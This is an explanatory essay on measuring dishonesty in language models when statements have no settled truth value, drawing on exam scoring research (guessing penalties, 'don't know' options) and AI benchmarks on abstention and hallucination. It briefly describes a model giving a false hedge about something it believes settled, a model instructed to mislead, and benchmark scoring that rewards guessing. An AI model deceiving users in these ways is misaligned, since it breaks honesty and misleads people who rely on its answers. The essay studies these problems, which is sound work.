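# Measuring dishonesty in language models when some statements have no settled truth value

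## What an honesty test measures and why some statements cannot be marked true or false

An honesty benchmark is a set of questions or statements that researchers use to estimate how far people can trust what a language model tells them. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from large bodies of text and produce text in reply. To score a model for honesty, researchers compare its answers either with an answer key, which gives the response or spread of responses that earns credit, or with what the model itself appears to believe. Both comparisons work best on statements that someone can mark true or false, but many statements can't be marked that way. Examiners have written and scored true/false items for about a century, and they met this problem long before chatbots existed.

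Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether there are 25 prime numbers below 100, and then whether there is life on any planet outside the solar system, and it answers "It is unclear" both times. That answer is right about life on other planets, since nobody has the evidence, but wrong about the primes, since anyone can list and count them. A grader who saw only the replies could not tell which was right. A statement is settled if its wording and the evidence at the time of the test allow a test writer to mark it true or false. The claim about primes is settled, while the claim about life elsewhere is unsettled.

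Whether the bad reply was also dishonest depends on what the model believed. If the model had the count right but still called the question unclear, it gave a false hedge by presenting as unsettled something it believed was settled. If it had miscounted or had no idea, it was wrong about the state of the question but not dishonest.

### Accuracy, honesty and calibration

Accuracy is a match between belief and the world. Honesty is a match between statement and belief, and Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, draw the line between the two in the same place. Calibration concerns probabilities: of all the statements to which a calibrated respondent gives a 60% chance, about 60% prove true. (Language models may have no beliefs in the sense in which people have them. Researchers who speak of a model's belief usually mean the answer it gives consistently when nothing in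 the prompt pushes it towards another.)

An example with ten yes/no questions shows how accuracy, calibration and honesty differ. Suppose a model leans toward one answer on each question with 60% confidence, and six of those answers are correct. Its accuracy is 60% and its calibration is perfect. If it states each answer flatly, without "probably", it is honest in the narrow sense that it says what it thinks is more likely, though a listener will think it is far surer than it is. If the same model is instructed to mislead and states the opposite of each answer, its beliefs are as accurate and well calibrated as before, but it is not honest at all, and four of its ten statements are still true. A benchmark that checked the statements against the facts would give the honest model six out of ten and the dishonest one four.

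The flat assertions are the target of *The Polite Liar* (2025), which argues that calibration metrics evaluate probability distributions the user never sees, while the user has only the sentences to go by. One way to bring the sentences in is a measure that *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) sets out under the name of faithful calibration. For a response of L sentences it is

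F = 1 − (1/L) Σ |dec(s) − conf(s)|

where dec(s) is how decisive a sentence sounds to human readers, from 0 to 1, and conf(s) is the model's own confidence in it. A flat assertion (dec = 1) held at 60% confidence scores 0.6. The same claim with a "probably" that readers hear as about 60% scores 1. The facts appear nowhere in the formula, so in spite of its name this is closer to a graded measure of honesty than to calibration in the usual sense.

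*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) defines its goal as a confidence score equal to the model's expected accuracy on the question, which is calibration. Researchers estimate that accuracy by sampling several answers and taking the share that are right. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Liu, Dhole and colleagues, 2025) calls a model honest if it answers only when the conclusion follows from the premises and abstains otherwise. So three papers with "honest" or "honesty" in their full titles measure three different things.

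Contested definitions are common in language model benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 of them and found that 78.2% included a definition of what they measured, but that 47.8% of those definitions were contested. For honesty, the narrow sense, which compares a model's statement with its belief, is the one worth protecting because it is the only one of the three that distinguishes an ignorant model from a lying one.

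### Four ways to be unsettled

Some statements are unsettled because nobody has yet found conclusive evidence. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, remained unsettled for 167 years. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof found with Anthropic's model Claude, and that two organisations that work on computer-checked mathematics endorsed it the next day. A benchmark item with the key "open" was therefore correct on 19 November and wrong on 21 November, so answer keys need dates. The date also matters for judging the respondent, since a model whose training data stop in the summer of 2026 may honestly report the problem as open.

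Other statements cannot be marked true or false because a necessary fact is missing. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 20 datasets that tests whether models abstain when they should, gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. "The dog should get 100 mg" is true if the dog weighs 20 kg and false if it weighs 10 kg. Knowing the dog's weight would settle the question. Kirichenko and colleagues distinguish such underspecified questions from those with unknown answers, which stay unanswerable however much detail the user adds.

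The framing is equally at fault when nothing is missing but the statement presupposes a falsehood. The standard example in philosophy is "The present king of France is bald." Bertrand Russell counted it as false, while P. F. Strawson held that the question of its truth does not arise. A test designer can defend either answer key, but neither should give credit for "it is unclear", because the right response is that France has no king.

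Vagueness is a different problem because it can remain even when all the facts are known. *Vagueness* (Égré, 2026) contrasts "Mary has 11 siblings", which can be settled by counting, with "Mary has many siblings", which can remain doubtful after the count. Vague words have borderline cases, such as a man of 180 cm, who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. Measuring him again will not help. A test writer may still mark "He is tall" as true of a man of 210 cm, since a vague word causes difficulty only in or near its borderline cases. It is also unclear where the borderline cases begin, so a category reserved for them will have borderline cases of its own.

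Seeing vagueness where there is none leads people to stop looking for an answer too early. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of where a snake's tail begins. The tail can be found by tracing down from the rib cage, even though the question sounds as if it has no answer.

Finally, informed people disagree about some evaluative statements, such as "Eating meat is wrong", because their values differ. Evaluative wording alone does not make a statement unsettled. Hardly anyone disputes that torturing children for fun is wrong, and a benchmark that labeled both statements unsettled would reward a model for treating them as equally open.

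These kinds can overlap. "The French Revolution was a success" is vague about what counts as success, and people also disagree about whether the revolution's gains justified its harms. Separating the kinds is still useful because models handle some better than others. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, and found that they did fairly well on questions whose answers nobody knows but struggled with the rest. The share of cases in which models rightly withheld an answer ranged from nearly all on one set of "known unknowns" to nearly none on a set of medical questions with patient details missing. An average score across such a collection therefore depends heavily on how many questions of each kind it includes.

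### No truth value, no key, no knowledge

"It is unclear" can mean any of three things. "Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs on the day he died" is true or false, but no one will ever be able to find out which. "A man of 180 cm is tall" may have no truth value at all. "Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a respondent may never have heard of Bissau. The fitting replies are, respectively, "nobody can tell", "there is no definite answer" and "I don't know". The last is an abstention, which reports only the respondent's own state of knowledge. The other two describe the statement and, unlike a sincere "I don't know", can be wrong about it.

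Benchmarks often treat admitting ignorance and saying that a question has no answer as the same response. Kirichenko and colleagues define abstention broadly enough to include both, along with adding a caveat, and their grader returns a single yes or no covering all three. The grading instructions in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise accept two replies to a subjective question: that it has no single objective answer, or that the answer is not known. This does little harm when the aim is to stop models from making things up, but more when the aim is to measure honesty, because a model that knows a question is unanswerable and says only that it doesn't know the answer gets the same mark as one that says the question is unanswerable.

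Adding a third label does not by itself remove the ambiguity. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) tries to read from a model's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true, false or neither. "Neither" means that the model's knowledge supports both the statement and its negation too weakly to reach a set threshold. The false sentence about Bissau therefore belongs under "neither" for a model that never encountered Bissau in training. This makes the label useful for studying what a model has learned, but a poor guide to whether a statement has a settled truth value.

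Liu and colleagues observe that earlier honesty benchmarks mostly tested whether models recognise their own limits, and often confused this with recognising that a question has no answer. To separate the two, they write puzzles about the prices of dishes, in which each sentence links one price to another, and then delete a link so that the price in question no longer follows from the text. The correct reply is then "Unknown" for every reader, because the puzzle needs no outside knowledge.

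Philosophers disagree about which statements lack a truth value. Epistemicists such as Timothy Williamson hold that "tall" has an exact cut-off that speakers cannot locate, so a man of 180 cm either is tall or is not. Égré calls this view controversial and favours an account that involves both open meaning and ignorance. Philosophers are also divided over evaluative statements. Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers for *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 69% of those who answered accept or lean towards cognitivism, the view that moral judgments express beliefs, which can be true or false, and 21% towards non-cognitivism, which denies this. On a related question, 62% accept or lean towards moral realism, roughly the view that there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion, and 26% towards anti-realism.

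A test designer still has to choose an answer key. For the man of 180 cm, "unsettled" is the right key whether his tallness is an unknowable fact or there is no fact about it. "Contested" works in a similar way for the ethics of meat, because it describes the state of opinion without taking a position on metaethics. Whether there is a fact starts to matter when a test asks for probabilities. If there is a hidden fact about the man's tallness, 50% makes sense as an estimate of it. If there is no fact, it is hard to see what could make 50% right or wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Stephen Schiffer to give up the classical rules of probability for such cases. On that proposal, if Donald is a borderline case of both "old" and "bald", one should be as confident that he is old and bald as that he is old.

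### Reliability, validity and the parts of a test

Educational testing has terms for the problems that arise when a test treats unsettled statements as settled. The field's main reference is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). A test is reliable to the extent that repeating it gives the same scores. Validity is the extent to which evidence supports a particular interpretation of those scores, such as "this model lies less than that one", for a particular use. The same list of questions can therefore be valid for one purpose but not for another. The construct is what the test is meant to measure, here honesty. NCME's *Assessment Glossary* defines construct-irrelevant variance as variance in scores that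 comes from extraneous factors and distorts what the scores mean.

A test might have 100 statements, 80 of them settled and 20 borderline or contested, with those 20 marked true or false on the test writer's personal judgment. If two models know all 80 facts and guess at random on the rest, each has an expected score of 90, with a standard deviation of √(20 × ¼), or about 2.2 points. On any one run, one model may therefore beat the other by three or four points through luck. This is a failure of reliability, and running the test again will expose it. If each model instead gives the same answers to the 20 statements every time, the scores repeat exactly and the test looks reliable, but the gap between the models reflects how often each agrees with the test writer's opinions. An arbitrary key is easy to miss because it damages the test's validity without affecting its reliability.

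Many benchmark makers don't seem to check for either problem. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 53.4% of the articles offered some evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. These percentages are themselves uncertain, because when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

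Bean and colleagues divide a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and the claim based on the result. To find where an honesty score goes wrong, we need to divide the test more finely, into the statement, the answer key, the response options, the scoring rule, the grader and the summary number. Consider "A man of 180 cm is tall" again. The writer could replace "tall" with "taller than 175 cm", which has a clear answer. If the statement stays as it is, the key could be "true", "false", "unsettled", or a distribution such as 60% true and 40% false taken from a panel of judges. If the response options are only "true" and "false", a respondent who recognises a borderline case cannot report it. The scoring rule sets the points for each response, including whether a wrong answer scores lower than a blank.

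A human grader or a judge model (a second language model that does the marking) must then decide whether a reply such as "he is on the tall side" amounts to "true". Exact text matching, which 81.3% of the benchmarks in the review used for at least part of their scoring, cannot handle such an answer well. The final score leaves out most of this detail. A model that scores 90 out of 100 may have got ten settled facts wrong, or it may have known every settled fact and been marked wrong by chance on ten statements with no settled truth value.

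## Guessing penalties and "don't know" options in human exams

A student who knows nothing about a subject will still get about half the answers right on a true/false test by guessing. When such tests came into wide use in the early twentieth century, many teachers regarded these points as undeserved. They also noticed that students scored higher on multiple-choice questions than on comparable questions with written answers. Frary's *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, a 1988 NCME teaching module, describes how examiners responded by subtracting points for wrong answers, a method called formula scoring. Under number-right scoring, the main alternative, an examiner counts only the correct answers, so a wrong answer scores the same as a blank.

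The size of the deduction comes from a simple picture of the student, who either knows an answer or guesses blindly. Suppose a student knows K answers and guesses at G other questions, each with k options. On average G/k of the guesses are right and G(k − 1)/k are wrong. The examiner sees only the number of right answers, R, and the number of wrong answers, W. But if every wrong answer is a failed guess, then W is about G(k − 1)/k, and the number of lucky guesses must be about W/(k − 1). Taking these away from R leaves an estimate of K:

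S = R − W/(k − 1)

A blank or a "don't know" counts as zero. In one of Frary's examples, a student taking a 50-question test with five options per question gets 25 right and 12 wrong, and leaves 13 blank. Fifteen blind guesses would produce, on average, 12 wrong answers and three right ones, so the formula subtracts three from 25 and gives a score of 22. On a true/false test k − 1 is 1, so the score is R − W, the number right minus the number wrong. A student who knows 60 of 100 statements and guesses at the rest can expect 80 right and 20 wrong, for a score of 60.

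Kanzow (2023), in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, traces R − W to a 1920 article by McCall and the general formula to Holzinger in 1924. Kanzow counts 21 scoring rules in all. One, from 1923, deducts three points for each wrong answer on a two-option question. Another, from 2007, is called "fair penalty" and awards half a point for the same mistake.

### When it pays to answer

Let a right answer earn 1 point and an abstention 0, and let a wrong answer lose L points, the error penalty. A student whose answer has probability p of being right can expect

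p − (1 − p)L

points from giving it. This is positive when p is greater than L/(1 + L), which is the answering threshold, t. A risk-neutral student, meaning one who cares only about the expected score, answers above the threshold and abstains below it.

Under formula scoring, the penalty L is 1/(k − 1), so the threshold t is 1/k, the chance that a blind guess is right. The probabilities of the k options add up to one, so the most likely option always has a probability of at least 1/k. A risk-neutral student therefore never gains by abstaining, even though examiners introduced the deduction to discourage guessing. Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993) reach this conclusion in *To Guess or Not to Guess* and recommend number-right scoring instead.

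The result is more surprising for true/false questions, where a wrong answer loses a full point, as much as a right answer earns. If a student thinks a statement has probability q of being true, marking it "true" succeeds with probability q and marking it "false" with probability 1 − q. One of these is always at least a half, which is all the student needs when the penalty L is 1, so abstaining can have a higher expected score only if L exceeds 1. On a four-option question, the same one-point penalty would make abstaining the better choice whenever the best option looked less than 50% likely. The table compares R − W with the 1923 rule, R − 3W, which has a threshold of 75%.

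| Probability that the chosen answer is right | Expected points with L = 1 | Expected points with L = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −1.0 |
| 60% | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| 75% | +0.5 | 0 |
| 80% | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| 95% | +0.9 | +0.8 |

The difference is large over a whole test. A well-calibrated student might be 95% sure of ten answers, 70% sure of five and 55% sure of another five. With L = 1, this student can expect 11.5 points from answering everything and 9 from answering only the ten near-certain questions. With L = 3, the student can expect 3 points from answering everything and 8 from answering only those ten.

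All this assumes that each statement is either true or false. If a test writer has marked "A man of 180 cm is tall" as true, a student's expected score for answering depends on how likely the writer was to mark it that way. A student who recognises a borderline case and leaves it blank gets zero, while one who can guess the writer's opinion at better than even odds gains on average by answering, so R − W encourages students to treat unsettled statements as settled. Raising L to 3 makes leaving a blank more attractive, but a student who sees that the statement has no definite answer still gets the same zero as one who doesn't know what the words mean.

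Students may also care more about passing than about a high expected score. Karlsson and Lunander (2025), in *Cutoff Point in Multiple Choice Examinations using Negative Marking*, consider a true/false test of 20 questions, scored R − W, with a pass mark of 13. A student who is certain of 13 answers and 80% sure of each of the other seven should stop at 13 and pass for certain, even though answering everything would give an expected score of 17.2. The resulting score understates what the student knows. A student who is certain of five answers and ignorant about the other fifteen can pass only by luck, and should guess on all but one of them. Leaving one question blank raises the chance of passing from just under 2% to just under 3%, because the score is always even when there are no blanks, so the student would need 14 to pass.

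Students' attitudes to risk also affect how they respond to a scoring rule. Instead of penalizing errors, some examiners give 1/k of a point for each blank, which is what a blind guess earns on average. A given set of answer sheets is ranked the same under this rule as under the penalty rule, since one score is a rescaling of the other, but students may answer differently under each. Espinosa and Gardeazabal, in *On the strategic equivalence of multiple-choice test scoring rules*, show that the best choices are the same under both rules only if students are risk-neutral. In a field experiment, they found differences between the rules consistent with risk aversion.

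### Knowledge between knowing and guessing

For some years after formula scoring was introduced, examiners told students not to guess. According to Frary, the psychometrician Frederick Davis objected in 1967 that students who ignored this instruction were likely to score higher than equally able students who obeyed it. Students can often rule out some options before guessing. Suppose a student can rule out one of the four options on each of 15 questions and picks at random among the other three. On average, five answers are right and ten are wrong, so the formula score is 5 − 10/3, or 1⅔ points, while a student with the same knowledge who leaves these questions blank scores zero on them.

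Davis proposed telling students to answer whenever they could rule out an option or had a hunch, and by 1988 most formula-scored tests included similar advice. Frary notes that some students still skipped questions because they mistakenly believed random guessing would lower their scores. This problem may be worse with true/false questions. Ruling out one of the two options settles the answer, so partial knowledge can only be a hunch, which students can easily dismiss.

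In 1975, the psychometrician Frederic Lord worked out when formula scoring would be worth using. According to *A test of Frederic Lord's premise relative to formula scoring*, formula scores estimate ability more efficiently than number-right scores if students leave blank only those questions on which they would otherwise guess completely at random. Several researchers tested whether students do this, and Frary's bibliography summarises their conflicting findings. Rowley and Traub found in 1977 that students who believed they knew nothing about a question still beat chance when they answered it. Cross and Frary found the same for skipped questions that year, and also that the points students gained by answering them were related to personality. Angoff and Schrader, using large samples, concluded in 1984 that answers to skipped questions would do no better than chance. Albanese reanalysed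 their study two years later and found a success rate above chance in one of its phases.

Students also make errors because they are sure of something false. *The effect of misinformation, partial information, and guessing* (1980) shows that misinformation always leads to lower expected scores than complete ignorance under each of six common scoring methods. Suppose ten statements deal with popular misconceptions, and a student who shares most of them gets three right. R − W gives −4, which makes no sense as an estimate of how many answers he knew. A more hesitant student with the same misconceptions leaves all ten blank and gets zero. Frary considers this advantage for hesitant students as undesirable as their disadvantage when they have partial knowledge. One could defend the negative score in a test of knowledge, since a false belief may do more harm than no belief. But it would be a poor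 measure of honesty, because the student sincerely reported what he believed.

The know-or-guess model is also wrong to assume that guessers choose evenly between "true" and "false". Jenkins (2025), in *Do True-False Question Variants Create Bias?*, tested 33 facts from a transportation engineering course, each written as both a true statement and a false one. For instance, about half of the 53 students saw the statement that a simple horizontal curve is a circular arc, and the others saw that it is an elliptical one. Students were right on 81.9% of the true versions but only 59.3% of the false ones. Wrong answers carried no penalty in this course, and almost everyone answered everything. The gap was statistically significant for 14 of the 33 facts, and students did better on the true version of all 14.

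If these students either knew a fact or guessed, the two percentages fit a class that knew 41% of the facts and marked "true" for 69% of its guesses. R − W would give the same 41% on a test with equal numbers of true and false statements, but 64% if all the statements were true and 19% if all were false. The 69% is a rough figure because some false versions may have been harder to spot. Still, anyone who uses R − W needs a balanced set of statements.

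In 1942, Lee Cronbach tried to correct for the habit of guessing "true" more often than "false" by making the penalties unequal. His rule, as Kanzow records it, takes off 62/38 of a point (about 1.63) for marking a true statement "false", but only 38/62 (about 0.61) for marking a false statement "true". A guesser who marks "true" 62% of the time then averages zero. Kanzow objects that recognising a true statement is usually no more or less important than recognising a false one. The rule also rewards students who don't read the statements. On a test with 50 true and 50 false statements, a student who marks every one "true" can expect about 19 points.

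### Who leaves questions blank

If every student answers every question, a penalty doesn't change how they rank. W is then the number of questions minus R, so a student's formula score follows directly from the number-right score. Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification*, simulated exams with five options per question under number-right scoring, formula scoring and R − W. When they set each rule's pass mark to require the same level of knowledge, all three rules passed and failed the same students. With a pass mark of 60% for all three, the knowledge a student needed rose from 50% under number-right scoring to 60% under formula scoring and 75% under R − W. This would make the exam harder but no better at telling students apart. A penalty can improve how well the exam tells students apart only by changing which questions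 they answer.

It therefore matters what students know about the questions they skip. Muijtjens, van Mameren and colleagues tested this at Maastricht University in *The effect of a 'don't know' option on test scores* (1999). Second- and third-year medical students took true/false tests at the end of a course module, with "don't know" as a third option. They then had to replace each "don't know" with "true" or "false". These replacement answers beat the score expected from blind guessing by 4.5% in one test and 5.9% in the other. If the figures are percentage points, the students got about 55 in 100 right, compared with the 50 expected from blind guessing.

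That small amount of knowledge per question adds up. Replacing the "don't knows" raised the average R − W score by 2.5 and 3.4 percentage points, between a fifth and a third of the standard deviation between students, which was 11 points. The loss is a problem only because it is unequal, since students who are less willing to guess lose more. Students answer "don't know" when their confidence falls below a personal threshold, which can differ between two students who are equally knowledgeable and equally sincere, so the answer isn't a pure report of ignorance.

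Ravesloot, Van der Schaaf and colleagues (2015), in *The don't know option in progress testing*, estimated how much such differences affect scores. They studied 337 Dutch radiology residents (doctors in specialist training) who took a progress test, a broad exam that trainees at every stage sit at regular intervals. They split its 200 true/false statements into two similar halves. Each resident took one half with a "don't know" option and R − W scoring, then the other with neither the option nor a penalty. The researchers used the number of correct answers on the second half to measure knowledge. After allowing for length of training, gender and group, this measure explained 27% of the variance in R − W scores, and use of "don't know" explained a further 8%. Among men with equal measured knowledge, those who used the option on ten more questions in a hundred had R − W scores about four points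 lower.

The 8% probably overstates the effect of caution. The number-right half was a fairly noisy measure of knowledge, with an average reliability of 0.62, so some of what "don't know" answers predicted may have been real ignorance that this half missed. Even so, the result agrees with the Maastricht experiment, where students' own replacement answers showed the points they had lost.

The largest study, *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing* (van Wijk, Donkers and colleagues, 2025), followed 5,914 students who took both the old and new versions of the Dutch medical progress test. Until 2022, the test had 200 multiple-choice questions, penalized errors, and let students choose a question mark for zero points. The medical schools replaced it with a computer-adaptive test, which picks each question according to the student's earlier answers and has no question mark.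 Among students with equal scores on the old test, those who had chosen the question mark more often generally did better on the new one. For first-year students, each additional standard deviation of question mark use was associated with a score 0.47 standard deviations higher on the new test. This coefficient fell steadily to 0.22 in year 5.

This can happen on a true/false test, for example, where each wrong answer cancels a right one. Suppose Anna gets 60 right and 20 wrong and leaves 20 blank, while Ben gets 50 right and 10 wrong and leaves 40 blank. Both score 40. If they could only guess on the questions they left blank, answering everything would give each about 70 right answers. But if they could get 60% of those questions right, Anna would end up with 72 and Ben with 74, so the original scores understated Ben's knowledge more than Anna's.

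Van Wijk and colleagues also sorted students into clusters with similar patterns of scores. Within the first- and second-year clusters, students who left more blanks still tended to do better later, but in year 5 this relationship mostly reversed. One cluster of 236 fifth-year students rarely used the question mark, scored above average on the old test and fell slightly below average on the new one. The researchers suggest that these students had used the option strategically to make the most of limited knowledge. The clusters are weaker evidence than the overall trend because the researchers formed them partly from the new scores, and grouping people by the outcome can itself distort or reverse a relationship. The two tests also differed in more than the question mark, since students could move freely between questions only in the old format.

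### Caution, gender and risk

Researchers who measured attitudes to risk found a weaker link to these differences than one might expect. Leite-Mendes, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of the attitude towards risk/ambiguity on examination grades*, gave questionnaires to medical students in Porto who had taken exams with 100 true/false statements and a penalty for errors. The students had left 37% of the statements blank in immunology and 36% in microbiology, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict how many they left blank. In immunology, students with middling scores on a scale of aversion to ambiguity in medicine left fewer blanks than those at either extreme, but this pattern did not appear in microbiology. The students filled in the questionnaires four months after the exams, and answers to a general question about taking risks may be a poor guide to what someone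 does with a doubtful statement in immunology.

Baldiga's *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* reports an experiment using practice questions from an American history test. When there was no penalty for wrong answers, everyone answered every question. When there was a penalty, women skipped significantly more questions than men, although they did not differ in knowledge or confidence. Differences in attitude to risk explained less than half of the gap. Test takers who skipped questions scored significantly worse than others with the same knowledge.

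It is less clear whether women lose marks as a result. In the radiology study, women used "don't know" on about three more questions per hundred than men with similar training and knowledge, but each use lowered their scores less, and overall they did no worse. Funk and Perrone, in *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, randomly varied which questions carried a penalty in the final exam of a microeconomics course with more than 500 students. Women did better than men on both kinds of question, and by more on those with penalties. Risk aversion affected which questions students answered but not their overall scores. The evidence that a penalty adds differences unrelated to knowledge is stronger than the evidence that it disadvantages one sex.

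A harsher penalty may reduce guessing on average, but bold students will still guess more than cautious ones, according to an encyclopedia entry on *Response Sets*. Cronbach therefore recommended in 1950 that examiners tell everyone to answer every question, unless the exam is meant to measure caution. The SAT, the American college admission test, switched to number-right scoring in 2016.

### The case for keeping "don't know"

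One of the two main arguments for a "don't know" option is that it reduces noise. If a student knows 60 of 100 true/false statements and guesses at the other 40, luck alone gives the number-right score a standard deviation of √(40 × ¼), or 3.2 points. For a beginner who knows 20 and guesses at 80, it is 4.5 points. Progress tests include many such beginners, since first-years sit the same exam as final-years. Ravesloot and colleagues cite a Canadian medical school where first-year students answered only about a fifth of the questions. Making them guess at the rest would add a lot of noise to their scores.

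The early results support this argument. In two tests at Maastricht, reliability was 0.72 and 0.74 with the "don't know" option, and 0.66 both times without it. The gap narrowed when the researchers kept only questions close to the core of the course. Among the radiology residents, average reliability was 0.74 with the option and 0.62 without, and nine of the ten comparisons favoured it. To make up the difference in those nine, the examiners would have needed to add between 33 and 230 questions to the original hundred. However, every resident took the half without the option second, so tiredness may explain part of the gap.

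Some of the extra reliability in the radiology study may come from differences in caution, which examiners want to keep out of the score. The reliability coefficient measures how consistently the questions in a test rank the same people. If caution loses points, a cautious student is likely to lose them throughout the test. This makes the scores more consistent without making them a better measure of knowledge.

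Cecilio-Fernandes, Medema and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of formula and number-right scoring in undergraduate medical training*, got the opposite result. They gave 298 students at four Dutch medical schools two tests of 100 multiple-choice questions, one under each scoring rule, and swapped the rules between two groups. They analysed the answers with the Rasch model, in which the chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between the student's ability and the question's difficulty. Reliability was 0.80 and 0.82 under number-right scoring but 0.73 and 0.77 under formula scoring. Formula scoring also produced more questions with odd results, 16 and 20 in the two tests compared with six in each under number-right scoring. In some of these, the students who got the question wrong were on average more able than those who got it right.

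The comparison isn't quite even. For formula scoring, the researchers used a version of the model with several ranked categories (right, question mark and different sizes of penalty), so a question could look odd in more ways than when answers were only right or wrong. They also calculated the reliabilities after removing the odd questions. The study shows that a "don't know" option doesn't always make a test more reliable, but I wouldn't conclude that it generally makes tests less reliable.

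The argument that guessing adds noise to scores is weaker for longer tests, because luck averages out over more questions. If a student guesses blindly on true/false questions, the share of right answers has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points over 100 questions, but only half a point over 10,000. The points that cautious students lose don't average out. Similarly, in a model summarised by the Paris School of Economics, the best scoring rule for a short test gives some credit for a blank, so that weak students don't add noise by guessing. For a long test, the best rule deducts points for a blank, because even weak students' answers then help to show how able they are.

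Researchers who have calculated the best penalty disagree. Espinosa and Gardeazabal, in *Optimal Correction for Guessing in Multiple-Choice Tests*, simulated students with different attitudes to risk and found that the penalty should be fairly high, because the harm to cautious students was small compared with the measurement error it prevented. Budescu and Bo (2015), in *Analyzing Test-Taking Behavior*, concluded that any penalty harms both students and examiners. Their simulated students followed prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses, and could misjudge their own knowledge. Karlsson and Lunander calculated that R − W could separate students above and below a pass mark better than number-right scoring when a student's confidence varied widely from question to question, but that it lost this advantage as students became worse at judging what they knew.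 Overconfidence did more damage than underconfidence. The case for a penalty therefore depends on how well test-takers can judge their own knowledge.

The other argument for a "don't know" option is that knowing one's limits is worth testing. A doctor who guesses at a diagnosis can do harm, and an exam that requires an answer to every question gives students no practice in admitting ignorance. Ravesloot and colleagues accept that if an exam is also meant to assess this skill, the effect of "don't know" answers on the score is no longer irrelevant to what the exam measures. Cecilio-Fernandes and colleagues make the related point that knowledge is of little use to someone unwilling to act on it.

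This is a good reason to test self-knowledge, but R − W is a poor way to do it. It combines a student's knowledge and willingness to answer into one number, so a bold student can get the same score as a better-informed but timid one. It also gives a risk-neutral student no reason to choose "don't know". Van Wijk and colleagues suggest certainty-based marking, in which students state how sure they are of each answer, as a possible alternative.

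There is also little sign that the option teaches students to recognise what they don't know. Cecilio-Fernandes and colleagues cite an earlier study of progress tests in which students in later years were more likely than first-years to guess and get the answer wrong. These students were less inclined to admit when they didn't know something, even though they knew more medicine and had taken exams with a "don't know" option for several years.

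## Penalties for wrong answers in language model tests

Most language model tests use number-right scoring, which gives no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in the Nature article *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this scoring encourages developers to build models that guess. Wrong guesses add to hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

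Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know", and one question asks for the birthday of an obscure botanist. A model that has never come across the botanist can guess a date and be right about once in 365 attempts. The expected score for answering is p, the probability of being right, which is above zero for any answer that might be correct. Abstaining is therefore never the best choice, however little the model knows.

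Guessing may raise a model's score only slightly while adding many false statements. Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly without guessing. On the other 400, one model abstains and the other guesses, getting 5% right. The guesser scores 620 and makes 380 false statements, while the abstainer scores 600 and makes none. Before the Nature article appeared, the same group reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

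A student can change tactics on the day of the exam after hearing the scoring rule, but a model's habits come largely from its training, so a benchmark influences them mostly through developers who choose training methods that raise the model's score. The algebra doesn't measure how strong that influence is. Kalai and colleagues want penalties in the benchmarks on which developers already compete, because a company could do badly on one more specialised test of hallucination without losing its place in the main rankings.

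OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that some real-world questions are unanswerable for a model of any size, so better knowledge won't remove the problem. A model can avoid answering such questions falsely by abstaining, but accuracy-only scoring gives it no credit for doing so.

### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the scoring rule. Each question comes with a threshold t, such as 0.75, and the prompt tells the model to abstain if its probability of being right is below t. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and an abstention scores t.

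This looks like a reward for abstaining rather than a penalty for errors, but it is the same rule on a different scale. Subtract t from each score and divide by 1 − t:

- right answer: (1 − t)/(1 − t) = 1
- abstention: (t − t)/(1 − t) = 0
- wrong answer: (0 − t)/(1 − t) = −t/(1 − t)

The last value is −L, because t = L/(1 + L) rearranges to L = t/(1 − t). A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to an error penalty of 1, 0.75 to a penalty of 3, and 0.9 to a penalty of 9. At t = 0 the penalty disappears and the rule becomes number-right scoring. The change of scale makes no difference to a risk-neutral respondent, as with the exam rule that gives points for blanks.

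If a model answers a share c of the questions and gets a share a of those right, its average score with the reward for abstaining is

ca + (1 − c)t = t + c(a − t)

A model that always abstains scores t. To score higher, a model must correctly answer more than a fraction t of the questions it attempts. If t = 0.75, a model that answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 60 right only ties with one that always abstains.

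Stating the threshold also makes comparisons fairer. A model that answers whenever it is at least 60% sure will do well with a penalty of 1 and badly with a penalty of 9. If models are told the penalty, a single model can adjust when it answers and score best at every threshold. Otherwise, only a model that is always right can do so. Ideally, the penalty would reflect the harm a wrong answer does, which is greater for a drug dose than for a film's release date. Kalai and colleagues consider that impractical for a general benchmark and argue that even a somewhat arbitrary threshold allows objective grading if the model is told what it is.

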